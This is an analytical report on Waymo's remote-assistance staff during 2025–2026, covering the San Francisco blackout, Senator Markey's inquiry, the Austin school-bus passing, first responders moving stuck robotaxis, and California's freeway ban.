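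At 5:14 p.m. dispatchers sent an ambulance toward Natoma and 7th Streets, but a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. City staff called Waymo at 5:28 to have the car moved, and again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Meanwhile, another Waymo was fully blocking Grant Avenue, where a fire engine needed to get through to a burning building. The city had already sent robotaxi companies two messages to avoid the area.

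Dispatchers couldn't easily reach Waymo either. They called its hotline for police and firefighters 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers were calling about the same cars that were waiting for fleet response, so the queues for the hotline and for fleet response had the same cause.

Mayor Daniel Lurie bypassed both queues. At 5:46 p.m. he texted Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, about the car on Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle story. He sent five such messages in three hours. At 8:24 Mawakana replied that all the locations had been clear since before 7, but that her staff had failed to tell him.

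Waymo had some warning that its hotline could fail. On June 8, 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers had to call the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

The city counted 42 separate incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymos blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Refusing new riders didn't free the cars already stuck, and the rest still had to cross dark intersections to reach a depot.

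Waymo and the city also disagree about how many cars emergency workers had to move. Waymo knew of two, and the city documented at least four. KQED reported that Waymo's own crews or tow trucks retrieved another 62. The city admits that its records are incomplete, that most of the extra 911 calls that day were unrelated to robotaxis, and that it can't always separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the outage.

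Waymo said in 2020 that its software needs no remote help with anything safety-critical or urgent. That may well have been true of the cars' own driving on December 20, since a stationary car can wait indefinitely without hitting anyone, but it was not true for the patient waiting for the ambulance.

### Fewer questions and earlier warnings

Waymo's main fix was to reduce the number of confirmation requests from its cars. Its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there use that information to cross dark intersections with fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights also triggers an internal alert, so that Waymo can respond sooner. Both measures were in place by the end of January 2026.

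This is probably a better solution than keeping hundreds of extra agents on standby, but it removes a check that Waymo once thought necessary. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been free to go without the additional confirmation. The 7,000 crossings support that view to some extent, but Waymo hasn't said how many involved a human answer, or how often an agent told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone.

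Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system for deciding which problems to handle first, according to SFCTA. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response program, told the March hearing that the company hadn't paused service immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. He took responsibility for the poor communication with the city. But he couldn't say how many staff Waymo had added for such surges and wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into Waymo's software.

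A blackout setting won't help much in other kinds of emergency. A legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, had already called for plans for lost communications and for overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews. If the local wireless network had failed along with the power, the cars couldn't have received any answers from remote assistants.

San Francisco, which has to plan for a major earthquake, asked the state to require each company to have an emergency plan that expands with its fleet and to rehearse it with local agencies. Waymo told the commission that the outage had raised no safety or reliability issues that its new rules needed to address.

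## Whether advice amounts to driving: the Senate inquiry and the school bus case, early 2026

After the power cut, San Francisco complained that Waymo's remote staff answered too slowly. In February 2026 Senator Markey asked whether people who guide a car from another state or country are in some sense driving it. Waymo said they are not, first at a Senate hearing and again in writing. In March, federal investigators reported that a Waymo in Austin had stopped for a school bus, requested help, received a wrong answer and driven past the bus while children were boarding.

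### The hearing on February 4

The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on the future of self-driving cars, *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026), while Congress was considering a national law for them. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the committee in his *Written Testimony* (2026) that Waymo had driven nearly 200 million miles "entirely without a human behind the wheel". He discussed the company's safety reviews and Chinese rivals in some detail but never mentioned its remote staff. He cited TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's safety case but not its audit of remote assistance.

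Markey had written to Waymo about those staff the day before, and he asked about them at the hearing. Peña said some of them work in the Philippines. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, quotes him as saying "they provide guidance; they do not remotely drive the vehicles", and complains that he avoided saying how many were abroad. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*, Markey objected to the overseas staff on safety and cybersecurity grounds. He also objected to the loss of American work, and The Blaze quotes him as saying, "It's another thing when the jobs just go completely overseas." SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) reports that lawmakers accused Waymo of putting Americans at risk.

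A senator also asked whether Tesla would accept liability if faulty software or hardware caused a crash. Tesla's witness said it would, and Peña said the same for Waymo, according to the transcript *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* (2026). But the question didn't cover a crash in which the software and hardware worked as designed and a remote agent gave the car a wrong answer.

### What Waymo denied

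In his letter of February 3, Markey (2026) accepted that remote staff don't directly control a car's steering, brakes or accelerator, but he argued that the difference between operating a car and giving its software specific directives "can be difficult to discern". He compared remote staff to aircraft dispatchers, who help plan flights from the ground and belong to a regulated profession.

McNamara, a former Navy pilot, rejected the comparison in Waymo's reply two weeks later, arguing that a dispatcher follows a flight from beginning to end, whereas a fleet response agent answers one request and moves on to another car. The difference is real but doesn't obviously favor Waymo, because a dispatcher three hours into a flight knows a good deal about it, while the agent has only just opened a video of the street. The reply also doesn't answer Markey's point about regulation.

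Waymo's central claim is that its agents give advice and support but "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". The word "directly" matters because agents can propose a path, and a car that accepts the proposal goes where the agent suggested. On Waymo's account, agents do not operate the steering and pedals while the car is moving.

Elsewhere in the letter, McNamara went further, writing "We do not utilize remote drivers" and that there are no humans at Waymo "who are able to start driving an AV remotely". The letter describes remote driving as a human performing the dynamic driving task, but the SAE International definition it cites also includes performing only part of that task in real time. McNamara probably meant to deny that too, having assigned all real-time driving to the software, but did not do so explicitly.

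### Two miles an hour

McNamara also disclosed a tool that comes close to remote steering. If a Waymo has stopped on a fast road in the lane beside the shoulder, a specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles an hour. The car travels a short distance "at fixed steering angles" until it is out of the lane. McNamara wrote that Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

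There is a good reason to be able to move a stopped car at 2 miles an hour. At that speed it could creep 50 feet onto the shoulder in 17 seconds. A roadside crew would need several minutes at best, and a car stopped in a freeway lane may be hit before the crew arrives.

Whether this counts as remote driving depends on details that McNamara left out. If the agent chooses the angle and judges from the video that the shoulder is clear, a human is doing some of the steering and watching, which SAE International would call remote driving even at walking pace. If the software chooses the angle, watches for obstacles and refuses to move when it finds one, the prompt is more like the suggestions agents give every day. The phrase "fixed steering angles" may mean that the software isn't planning its path in the usual way, but that is a guess. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers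 in US robotaxi operations*, a Reuters story on the letter, says more bluntly than Waymo did that only the Event Response Team "could move a stopped vehicle".

The tool doesn't contradict Waymo's central claim, which describes what agents do, because by Waymo's account no agent had used it on a real trip. The tool is harder to reconcile with the statement that nobody is able to start driving a car remotely, or with Waymo's 2020 statement that a remote assistant "cannot remotely control the vehicle". Both statements are about ability, and an agent who can make a stopped car roll onto the shoulder has at least some ability to control it remotely.

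The record of never using this capability is also short. Waymo had opened its freeway service to the public only three months before the letter, so there had been few occasions to use the capability. McNamara's statement covers only uses up to February 17, 2026, and later ones could easily stay private, since moving a stopped car out of a lane doesn't in itself produce a crash report.

Tesla, by contrast, told Markey that its staff may take direct control of a car as a last resort and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

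### The agents in the Philippines

About half of Waymo's agents work in two cities in the Philippines and half in Arizona and Michigan. The Philippine agents need a driver's license that the country's Land Transportation Office recognizes, a clean driving record, and upper-intermediate English (B2 on the European scale). Waymo supervises them through vendor companies and trains them in the road rules of the places where the cars drive. The Event Response Team works only from the United States. McNamara wrote that Waymo would keep a mix of local and international staff as it expands around the world.

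Markey thinks all of this work should be done in the United States, partly because of the risk of attack. He warned that hostile actors could physically seize an overseas center and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of cars. If Waymo's description of its tools is right, that overstates what they allow, because agents abroad can only make suggestions that the car may refuse, and they don't have the 2-mile-an-hour tool. But an attacker might be able to jam a city's streets without steering any cars, by giving hundreds of them bad answers or no answers, and San Francisco had just had roughly that kind of jam.

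McNamara also noted in his letter that Florida is the only state that requires remote operators to be in the United States. Waymo carries passengers in Miami, but he didn't say whether requests from there go only to agents based in the United States, or whether Waymo thinks the Florida rule applies to people who advise a car without operating it.

### What Waymo kept secret, and why

McNamara declined to answer three of Markey's requests. Markey had asked how often cars receive remote help and how often that help changes their plans. He had also asked for information on every crash, disengagement or near miss to which remote assistance contributed, and for internal policies, such as those on the number of cars per agent.

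McNamara called all of this confidential business information. Rivals at home and abroad could use it to learn how fast Waymo's engineering is progressing and how the company plans to grow. McNamara wrote that releasing some of it would also create a national security risk. A reply to a senator might become public, and the law would not protect any trade secrets in it. McNamara offered to keep talking to Markey's office instead.

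The commercial argument for secrecy is plausible for the request rate, because a competitor could use it to estimate what Waymo spends on remote labor per mile and might work out in which cities the software performs poorly. The argument is much weaker for the incidents, because a list of wrong answers and their consequences would embarrass Waymo far more than it would help anyone build a robotaxi.

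Waymo defended its openness by pointing out that it doesn't redact the narratives in the collision reports it sends to NHTSA. That is more open than some of its competitors are, but it doesn't fill this gap. The narrative of the January 2024 incident in San Francisco, in which a moped rider fell in front of a Waymo, left out the remote worker's mistake. And when a car illegally passes a school bus without touching anyone, as happened in Austin five weeks before McNamara signed the letter, there is no collision to report.

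The other companies also refused, for somewhat different reasons. May Mobility wrote that its rate keeps changing and that companies have no standard way to count, so publishing the numbers could mislead people. This is a better reason than secrecy, but a regulator could solve the problem by defining how to count.

Markey's letter cited a 2021 Reuters article in which an anonymous former Waymo remote operator reportedly described having to "disengage" the software about 30 times a day. Waymo had publicly reported only 21 disengagements for all of 2020, over more than 600,000 miles. The two numbers probably measure different things, because California's disengagement reports cover test driving and leave out remote assistance. But nobody outside Waymo can confirm that without the figures Waymo withheld.

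### Markey's five findings

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published its report on March 31, based on the replies from Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Aurora, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro. It made five findings:

1. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.
2. Only Waymo uses remote staff overseas.
3. Only at Waymo does a substantial share of the remote staff lack a US driver's license.
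4. The delay on the connection varies a lot between companies, and each seems to decide for itself how much is safe.
5. Every company claimed that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin case casts doubt on this.

The refusals matter most, because they prevent outsiders from knowing how much the cars depend on people. The finding about delay is the weakest. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, but the office conceded that no research has identified a delay that makes remote advice dangerous. The research it cited was about remote driving, where delay matters far more.

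The finding about licenses is factually sound but harder to weigh. Passing an American driving test shows some knowledge of American rules, and a person who has never driven in Texas may not know them all. Waymo says it teaches agents the rules itself and certifies them for each type of request. Comparing the error rates of the two groups of agents could show whether that is as good as a license, but only Waymo could make that comparison.

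Markey's position is milder than some of the report's language. In a letter the same day asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) wrote that remote staff "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. He was also working on a bill to regulate them, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### The wrong answer in Austin

The evidence for the fifth finding came from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, on East Oltorf Street in Austin.

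A westbound school bus had stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The street has two through lanes each way and no median, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop and stay stopped. An empty eastbound Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. While it waited, three westbound cars passed the bus.

The Waymo then sent fleet response the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past on the Waymo's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind the Waymo followed it. Nobody crashed or got hurt.

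Six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them driven by people. The Waymo's software had initially done better than those drivers, because it stopped and correctly identified that the bus might be loading. A safety driver is supposed to step in when the software makes a mistake, but in this case a remote adviser's answer led the car to pass the bus after the software had correctly stopped.

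The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey suggested that the agent might have erred because they lacked a US driver's license or because a slow connection showed them an outdated picture, but neither explanation fits well. The NTSB had reported four weeks earlier that the agent was in Michigan. The agents who hold only local licenses are in the Philippines, so this one almost certainly had an American license, and Waymo's American centers have the faster connection. The agent also needed only to look at the bus's lights to answer the question, and did not need to know Texas law. Delay could explain the answer only if the bus had switched on its signals at the very last moment, and the Waymo had already been stopped long enough for four other cars to pass.

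The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asked both whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and "No" could be the answer to either. The agent may also have seen four drivers go past and assumed the bus wasn't loading, or may have been careless. The NTSB hasn't said which, or how long the agent looked.

The case was still open in September 2026, when the NTSB described its account as preliminary and had not determined the probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

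### The other school buses

Most of the known school bus cases have no public link to fleet response, and in the earlier ones the software was at fault. Waymo explained that fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on December 10. Its cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. After an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, a Waymo that had stopped for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus and drove on to make room. Waymo knew of 12 citations, and it had sent corrected software to all 3,067 affected cars by November 17.

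The Austin agent's mistake came eight weeks later, so the car was presumably running the corrected software. The software may have worked as intended, since the car remained stopped until it received an answer. Waymo wrote that the new software included other improvements around school buses, but did not say whether one was to request confirmation from a person.

At the February hearing, Senator Ted Cruz asked Peña what Waymo had done about the school bus incidents. According to the transcript, Peña described software changes and work with the Austin school district to collect data on different patterns of bus lights. He said Waymo's cars handle thousands of school bus encounters safely every week. He didn't tell Cruz that a remote agent had caused one of the incidents three weeks earlier.

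Koopman, writing soon after the NTSB opened its investigation, rejected Waymo's claim that its cars had been better than human drivers from the start. He roughly calculated that Waymo's record on passing school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. He also noted that the Austin district had asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours and that Waymo had refused. Austin probably features so heavily in the record because its buses have cameras that catch drivers who ignore the stop arm, and cases in other cities may have gone unrecorded.

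On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymos to find out whether the recall had fixed the problem, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), Austin schools had documented 19 violations and Atlanta schools six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it has had no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026).

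That suggests Waymo fixed something in the spring, though the summer holidays account for part of the lull in incidents. NHTSA plans to determine what caused the incidents that followed the recall. If several of them involved wrong answers from remote agents, a software recall alone could not have fixed the problem.

### A child in Santa Monica

On January 23, eleven days after the Austin incident, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car waiting in a line of traffic and ran into the road between that car and the SUV in front of it. The Waymo, which was going 17 miles an hour, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, walked to the curb, and reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened its own investigation within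 the week.

At the Senate hearing, Cruz cited a report that the car had slowed to 6 miles an hour. Peña said it had braked hard and responded faster than Waymo's model of an attentive human driver would have. Neither a remote adviser nor a remote driver could have helped in the moment before the impact.

After the crash, a fleet response agent in Novi called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the curb north of the site, where it waited for the police. Waymo designs its cars to pull over after a collision with or without a response from staff, but by the NTSB's account this one stopped in its lane and moved to the curb after the agent gave it directions. The NTSB doesn't explain the difference.

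Waiting was probably the better choice. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 didn't wait. An agent who can look through the cameras before the car moves has a chance of noticing where the injured person is. But waiting meant that in Santa Monica a human decided that a car that had just hit a child should move again, and told it where to go, while the software steered and braked. Most people would find it odd to say the agent only provided a bit of extra information.

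### Koopman's case that advisers are drivers

Koopman argues that robotaxis have remote drivers "in a very real sense", even though nobody steers them from afar, because driving includes perceiving and understanding what is on the road. Driving safely requires knowing whether a traffic light is red, so if the software can't tell and a person supplies the color, that person has done part of the driving. Koopman points out that this happened in the San Francisco incident of January 2024.

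At the hearing, Peña said that the car is always "in charge of" the driving task, which Koopman thinks is different from saying that the car performs all of that task. Peña also called the human's contribution "just one additional input". Koopman counters that an accelerator pedal has also been one computer input among many for decades, and the person pressing it is still a driver.

The day after the hearing, Koopman wrote that he wanted Waymo to state in writing that its remote assistants are not drivers, because he thought such a statement would bind the company. The letter of February 17 came close to that, but it doesn't answer his argument, because he and Waymo disagree about what "driver" means.

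Waymo has the stronger argument under the industry's definition. In SAE International's example of the empty bag, the remote assistant recognizes something the software couldn't, just as Koopman describes, and this still counts as assistance. His argument works better as a criticism of the definition. SAE International says the software performs the complete driving task while it receives help, but also counts recognizing objects as part of that task. These claims can't both be strictly true when a human recognizes the object.

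Koopman also suggests that a Waymo might drop to Level 2 for tens of seconds while it gets help and then return to Level 4. This is less convincing, because at Level 2 a human watches the road the whole time and is ready to step in, and fleet response agents don't do that. If a child had run in front of the Austin car while it waited for its answer, the software would have had to brake, and nobody in Novi would have been expected to.

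Another objection is that a passenger who tells the driver the light has changed isn't driving, and neither is a police officer who waves a car through. But the driver in those cases can check, and the law expects it. The Waymo in Austin sent its question because its software couldn't determine the answer from its sensor data.

Koopman mainly wants somebody to be accountable and the people giving advice to be properly qualified. Neither strictly requires calling them drivers, since a state could set standards for them as remote advisers and hold the company liable for their errors. Koopman says the real question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together, and the label makes no difference to that.

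### Answers the car can't check

Waymo responds to worries about bad advice by saying that the car can reject it. McNamara wrote that the software can turn down any suggestion, and that it "is designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe". The second statement is more specific and more persuasive, but it covers only path suggestions.

When a remote agent suggests a path, the car can check it against its own data, as it did when it waited for the cyclist in Waymo's video, so a mistaken suggestion usually causes only a delay.

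The situation is different when the car asks for a fact it couldn't determine itself. The Austin car could compare the agent's "No" only with its own uncertain view of the bus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software is unsure whether the signals are on at 1,000 buses, that they are on at 600, and that agents answer correctly 99 percent of the time. Agents will wrongly say "No" for 6 of the 600 buses with their signals on, and rightly say "No" for 396 of the other 400. "No" is therefore correct 98.5 percent of the time, and software that relies on its agents' answers will proceed.

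Such an answer would leave the car with substantial uncertainty only if it had already put the probability that the signals were on at about 99 percent. With that estimate, it would have had little reason to send the question. The option to reject advice is therefore less useful the more the car needs the advice.

The car keeps watching for people as it passes, a point Waymo made about the school buses in its recall report. In San Francisco in 2024, this protection stopped the car before it touched the moped. It did not prevent the Santa Monica collision, in which a child came out from between two vehicles and the car hit her even though, by Waymo's account, it braked at once. Drivers have to stop for school buses because children step out from where nobody can see them. By the time the sensors detect a child, a remote adviser's wrong answer may already have put the car too close to stop.

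Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus. If the two agents' mistakes were unrelated, the 6 wrong answers in 1,000 would fall to 6 in 100,000. But the mistakes would be partly related, because both agents would see the same video, and glare that fooled one might well fool the other.

The car could also stay where it is until the bus leaves. At an ordinary stop this takes a minute or so and requires no answer from anyone. But if the bus is parked for the day with nobody in it, the Waymo blocks a lane until somebody tells it to go. A sensible compromise might be to make "No" harder to accept than "Yes", since a mistaken "Yes" only keeps the car waiting. McNamara didn't say whether Waymo's software makes this distinction.

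## What people still had to do for the cars, March to December 2026

The agent in Novi who misjudged the school bus had received a question from the car. Most of the failures that became public from March 2026 on were of two other kinds. In some, remote advice didn't get a stuck car moving, so a police officer or firefighter had to drive it. In others, remote advice apparently played no part, because the car drove into a closed freeway lane without registering a problem. By late November, California had banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo was using freeways only for tests with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

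### A bigger fleet in more cities

Waymo's two recalls in November each cover 4,488 vehicles, which seems to be the whole fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company had just over 3,000 vehicles in February, so the fleet grew by about half in nine months. Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to InsideEVs, the car site that published Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. To reach that number, the fleet would have to more than quadruple in 13 months.

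Waymo's February figure of more than 400,000 paid trips a week predates most of this growth. If each car still makes as many paid trips as it did then, the total would be around 600,000 a week. This estimate is rough because a recall includes cars that aren't carrying passengers.

Published counts of Waymo's cities differ. Waymo served six in February. In November Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, gave 15 cities, and Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gave 15 metropolitan areas, while other reports that month said 13. Counts also differed in August, when *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) gave eleven and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) gave 15, five days apart. Waymo enters a city in stages, so some counts may leave out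 places where only employees or invited riders can use the cars. Fifteen is probably the number of metropolitan areas with driverless cars on the road, and the lower counts probably leave out those where the public can't yet order one.

The service areas grew too. In August, California approved an expansion around San Francisco and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles within a week in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That was five times the area around Chandler where Waymo opened its driverless service in 2020.

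### The ambulance in Austin

At 1:58 a.m. on Sunday, March 1, the first 911 call came in about a mass shooting near a beer garden on West Sixth Street in Austin. Four people died, including the gunman, and 15 were injured. About eight minutes after the call, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, ambulance commander Roger Patterson said in city testimony reported by the Austin Chronicle.

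The car had come to pick up a passenger and was attempting a U-turn when it stopped sideways across the road. Axios reconstructed the next two minutes from a bystander's video. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned the code on the side of the car with his phone, which connected him to Waymo. About 30 seconds later, he got into the front seat. With help from Waymo's staff, he then took nearly a minute to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police said the delay had no serious consequences.

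Waymo's procedure for police worked roughly as intended, and a roadside crew would not have been much faster. But it took an officer about a minute and a half during a mass shooting, and it depended on that officer knowing how to use the code.

It isn't clear whether the car had requested help before the officer scanned the code. If it had done so as soon as it got stuck, fleet response would have had at least 30 seconds to answer, and Waymo says an answer usually takes seconds. So there was probably time for remote advice. Either the car didn't request it early enough, nobody answered quickly, or the answer didn't help, and only Waymo's logs could show which.

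Axios describes the car as stuck between two tasks it was attempting at once. Koopman told Axios that people have "an amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation", and that machine learning performs worst in such situations. A remote agent is supposed to provide some of that human ability. But the agent had to rely on cameras, with an ambulance behind the car and frightened people around it. The agent could also only make suggestions to software that was already having trouble selecting an action.

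### When the nearest driver is a police officer

The Austin case was not the only one. Later in March, TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* used public records to identify at least six occasions on which first responders had to take over and move a Waymo. TechCrunch's *Who's driving Waymo's self-driving cars?* reports that at least two were at active crime scenes. Machine Herald's *Waymo Robotaxis Force First Responders Into Roadside Assistance Role* (2026), a machine-written summary of the investigation, says another was during a California wildfire.

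In Redwood City, south of San Francisco, the highway patrol had turned traffic around. One of Waymo's remote workers called 911 and said that "unfortunately our car is not able to turn around", according to a recording quoted in *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters*. The worker wanted officers to drive the car away and find the passenger another ride.

By the time of that call, someone at Waymo understood the problem, and nobody needed a split-second answer. It is unknown whether the car had sent a request or Waymo learned of the problem some other way, but either way the worker had no means of turning the car around. Tesla allows some remote driving, so somebody there could perhaps have done it from a desk. Waymo has good reasons to avoid remote driving, but without it, a person has to get into the car when advice fails, and the nearest person is often a police officer or firefighter.

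Six cases is a small number for a company of Waymo's size, but TechCrunch could count only those it found in records, and emergency officials were by then complaining of a more frequent problem. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, testified that responders were "having to be the ones to physically move" the cars, according to Futurism. A legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS argues that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidizing the development and operation of automated vehicles. The argument seems fair as long as Waymo doesn't pay for their time.

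Police officers in the street know best where a car should go, but they also found it awkward to talk to Waymo's remote staff. At a private meeting with federal regulators in March, Nicole Jones, an assistant chief of the San Francisco police, said that officers had to stick their heads into the cars to speak with the staff. Her department had asked for microphones on the outside, according to *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, a WIRED report.

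San Francisco had more Waymo jams on July 4. A holiday crowd can hold up many cars at once, as the power cut did in December.

### Riders who don't wake up

Removing the driver left people with some work unrelated to traffic, such as checking on sleeping passengers. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) opens with Ditto Kasendar, who fell asleep on his way home from a birthday party late one night in 2025 and woke to Los Angeles firefighters opening the car door and asking if he was all right.

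A taxi driver can try to wake a sleeping passenger by talking louder, and then perhaps by shaking their shoulder. Waymo's remote staff can look through the cabin camera and talk through the speakers. If the passenger doesn't respond, staff can't easily tell sleep from an overdose or a stroke, so calling 911 is the responsible choice. The car may have made no mistake, and a faster or better-trained agent would face the same problem. Waymo could first send its own roadside crew to knock on the window, but that would delay urgent medical help if the passenger really were ill.

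### Thirteen cars in freeway work zones

On freeways, the cars drove on into lanes that road crews had closed, instead of getting stuck. The table lists the events of 2026 in order. The first two rows come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the last two come from press reports on the November recall and California's ban.

| Date | What the cars did | What followed |
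|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its procedures |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19, decided on a recall on June 8 and began to resume on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes | Waymo changed its software on November 6 |
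| November 9 | Three more cars entered coned-off lanes | California banned driverless freeway operation on November 11, and Waymo filed another recall on November 19 |

Waymo said that in the spring events its software sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone, and at other times put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards and drove between the cones to get away from them. The Washington Times (2026) quoted Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, as saying it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that a couple described riding through a construction zone at speed with police following.

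The recall report doesn't record whether any of the 13 cars requested help. A car that failed to recognize the work zone would have had no reason to. If a car swerved to avoid another hazard, it may have detected the cones, but it had to choose between the two dangers too quickly for remote advice to help. At 60 miles an hour a car covers 440 feet in five seconds, so even a prompt reply would probably have arrived when the car was already among the cones.

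The passengers could see that something was wrong, but Rider Support typically takes up to a minute to answer, and a car at that speed travels a mile in a minute.

Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day in April, and all seven Bay Area entries happened on May 18. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but Waymo's cars run much the same software, so each one that reaches the same closure is liable to misread it in the same way. If someone at Waymo had known about the first Bay Area car within minutes, they might have kept the other six away. The report doesn't give the times of the entries, so we can't tell whether there was time to do this. There probably was in April, because eight days passed between the first event and the next five. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing all six on April 20, the day after the last of them.

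The recall covered 3,871 cars. When Waymo first filed the report with NHTSA on June 17, it described the fix only as software improvements and "additional operational protocols". It gave more detail in the amended version of July 2. The new software was supposed to recognize work zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. It also improved how a car responds to emergency vehicles when it may be in a work zone, which fits the couple's story about the police. Waymo's staff would do more to identify planned closures in advance, and the changes would "enable more Remote Assistance capability" once a car had entered a work zone.

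Waymo thus responded to a software failure partly with more remote help. Slowing down makes that help more useful, because the car would cover about 180 feet in five seconds at 25 miles an hour, instead of 440 feet at 60. But the help comes only after the car is where it shouldn't be, and only if the car or somebody watching its position has detected the error.

Koopman pointed out in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo had tried quick fixes before it ordered the recall, and he questioned how well the company had validated them, a criticism that looked stronger by November. He also asked how many other problems Waymo had patched without a recall or a news story.

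### Highway 101, a traffic break and the ban

On November 5 three Waymos entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo on Interstate 280 came up behind the California Highway Patrol during a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. Hogan explains that this lets crews clear a crash or debris ahead. The Waymo tried to get past. According to Rivers, it drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Potter describes an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

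There is no public sign that a car requested help in either case. There would have been time to do so in the traffic break, unlike at the cones, because a break lasts a while and the traffic is slow. A person watching the video would probably have understood the flashing lights and the zigzagging within a few seconds and could have advised the car to stay behind the police. But the car seems to have treated the patrol car as an ordinary slow vehicle to overtake, which would have given its software no reason to request help.

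The Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit on November 11, barring it from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways". The order became public six days later. The department's spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, said that driverless freeway operation posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Long Beach Post. He also mentioned the events of May 18. The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem, and Potter reports that the department gave no timeline.

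Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and nothing had been hit. Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reported that the company also "temporarily restricted freeway operations" in the rest of the country. That paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as well as in Los Angeles and the Bay Area. Rides on surface streets were unaffected.

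Waymo's recall reports list 13 events in the spring and 11 in the fall, when the cars should have been running the software from the June recall. These counts make it hard to accept Waymo's description of the episodes, quoted by Potter, as "largely isolated incidents". Waymo also often cites its crash record, but its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it is weak evidence about how the cars perform there.

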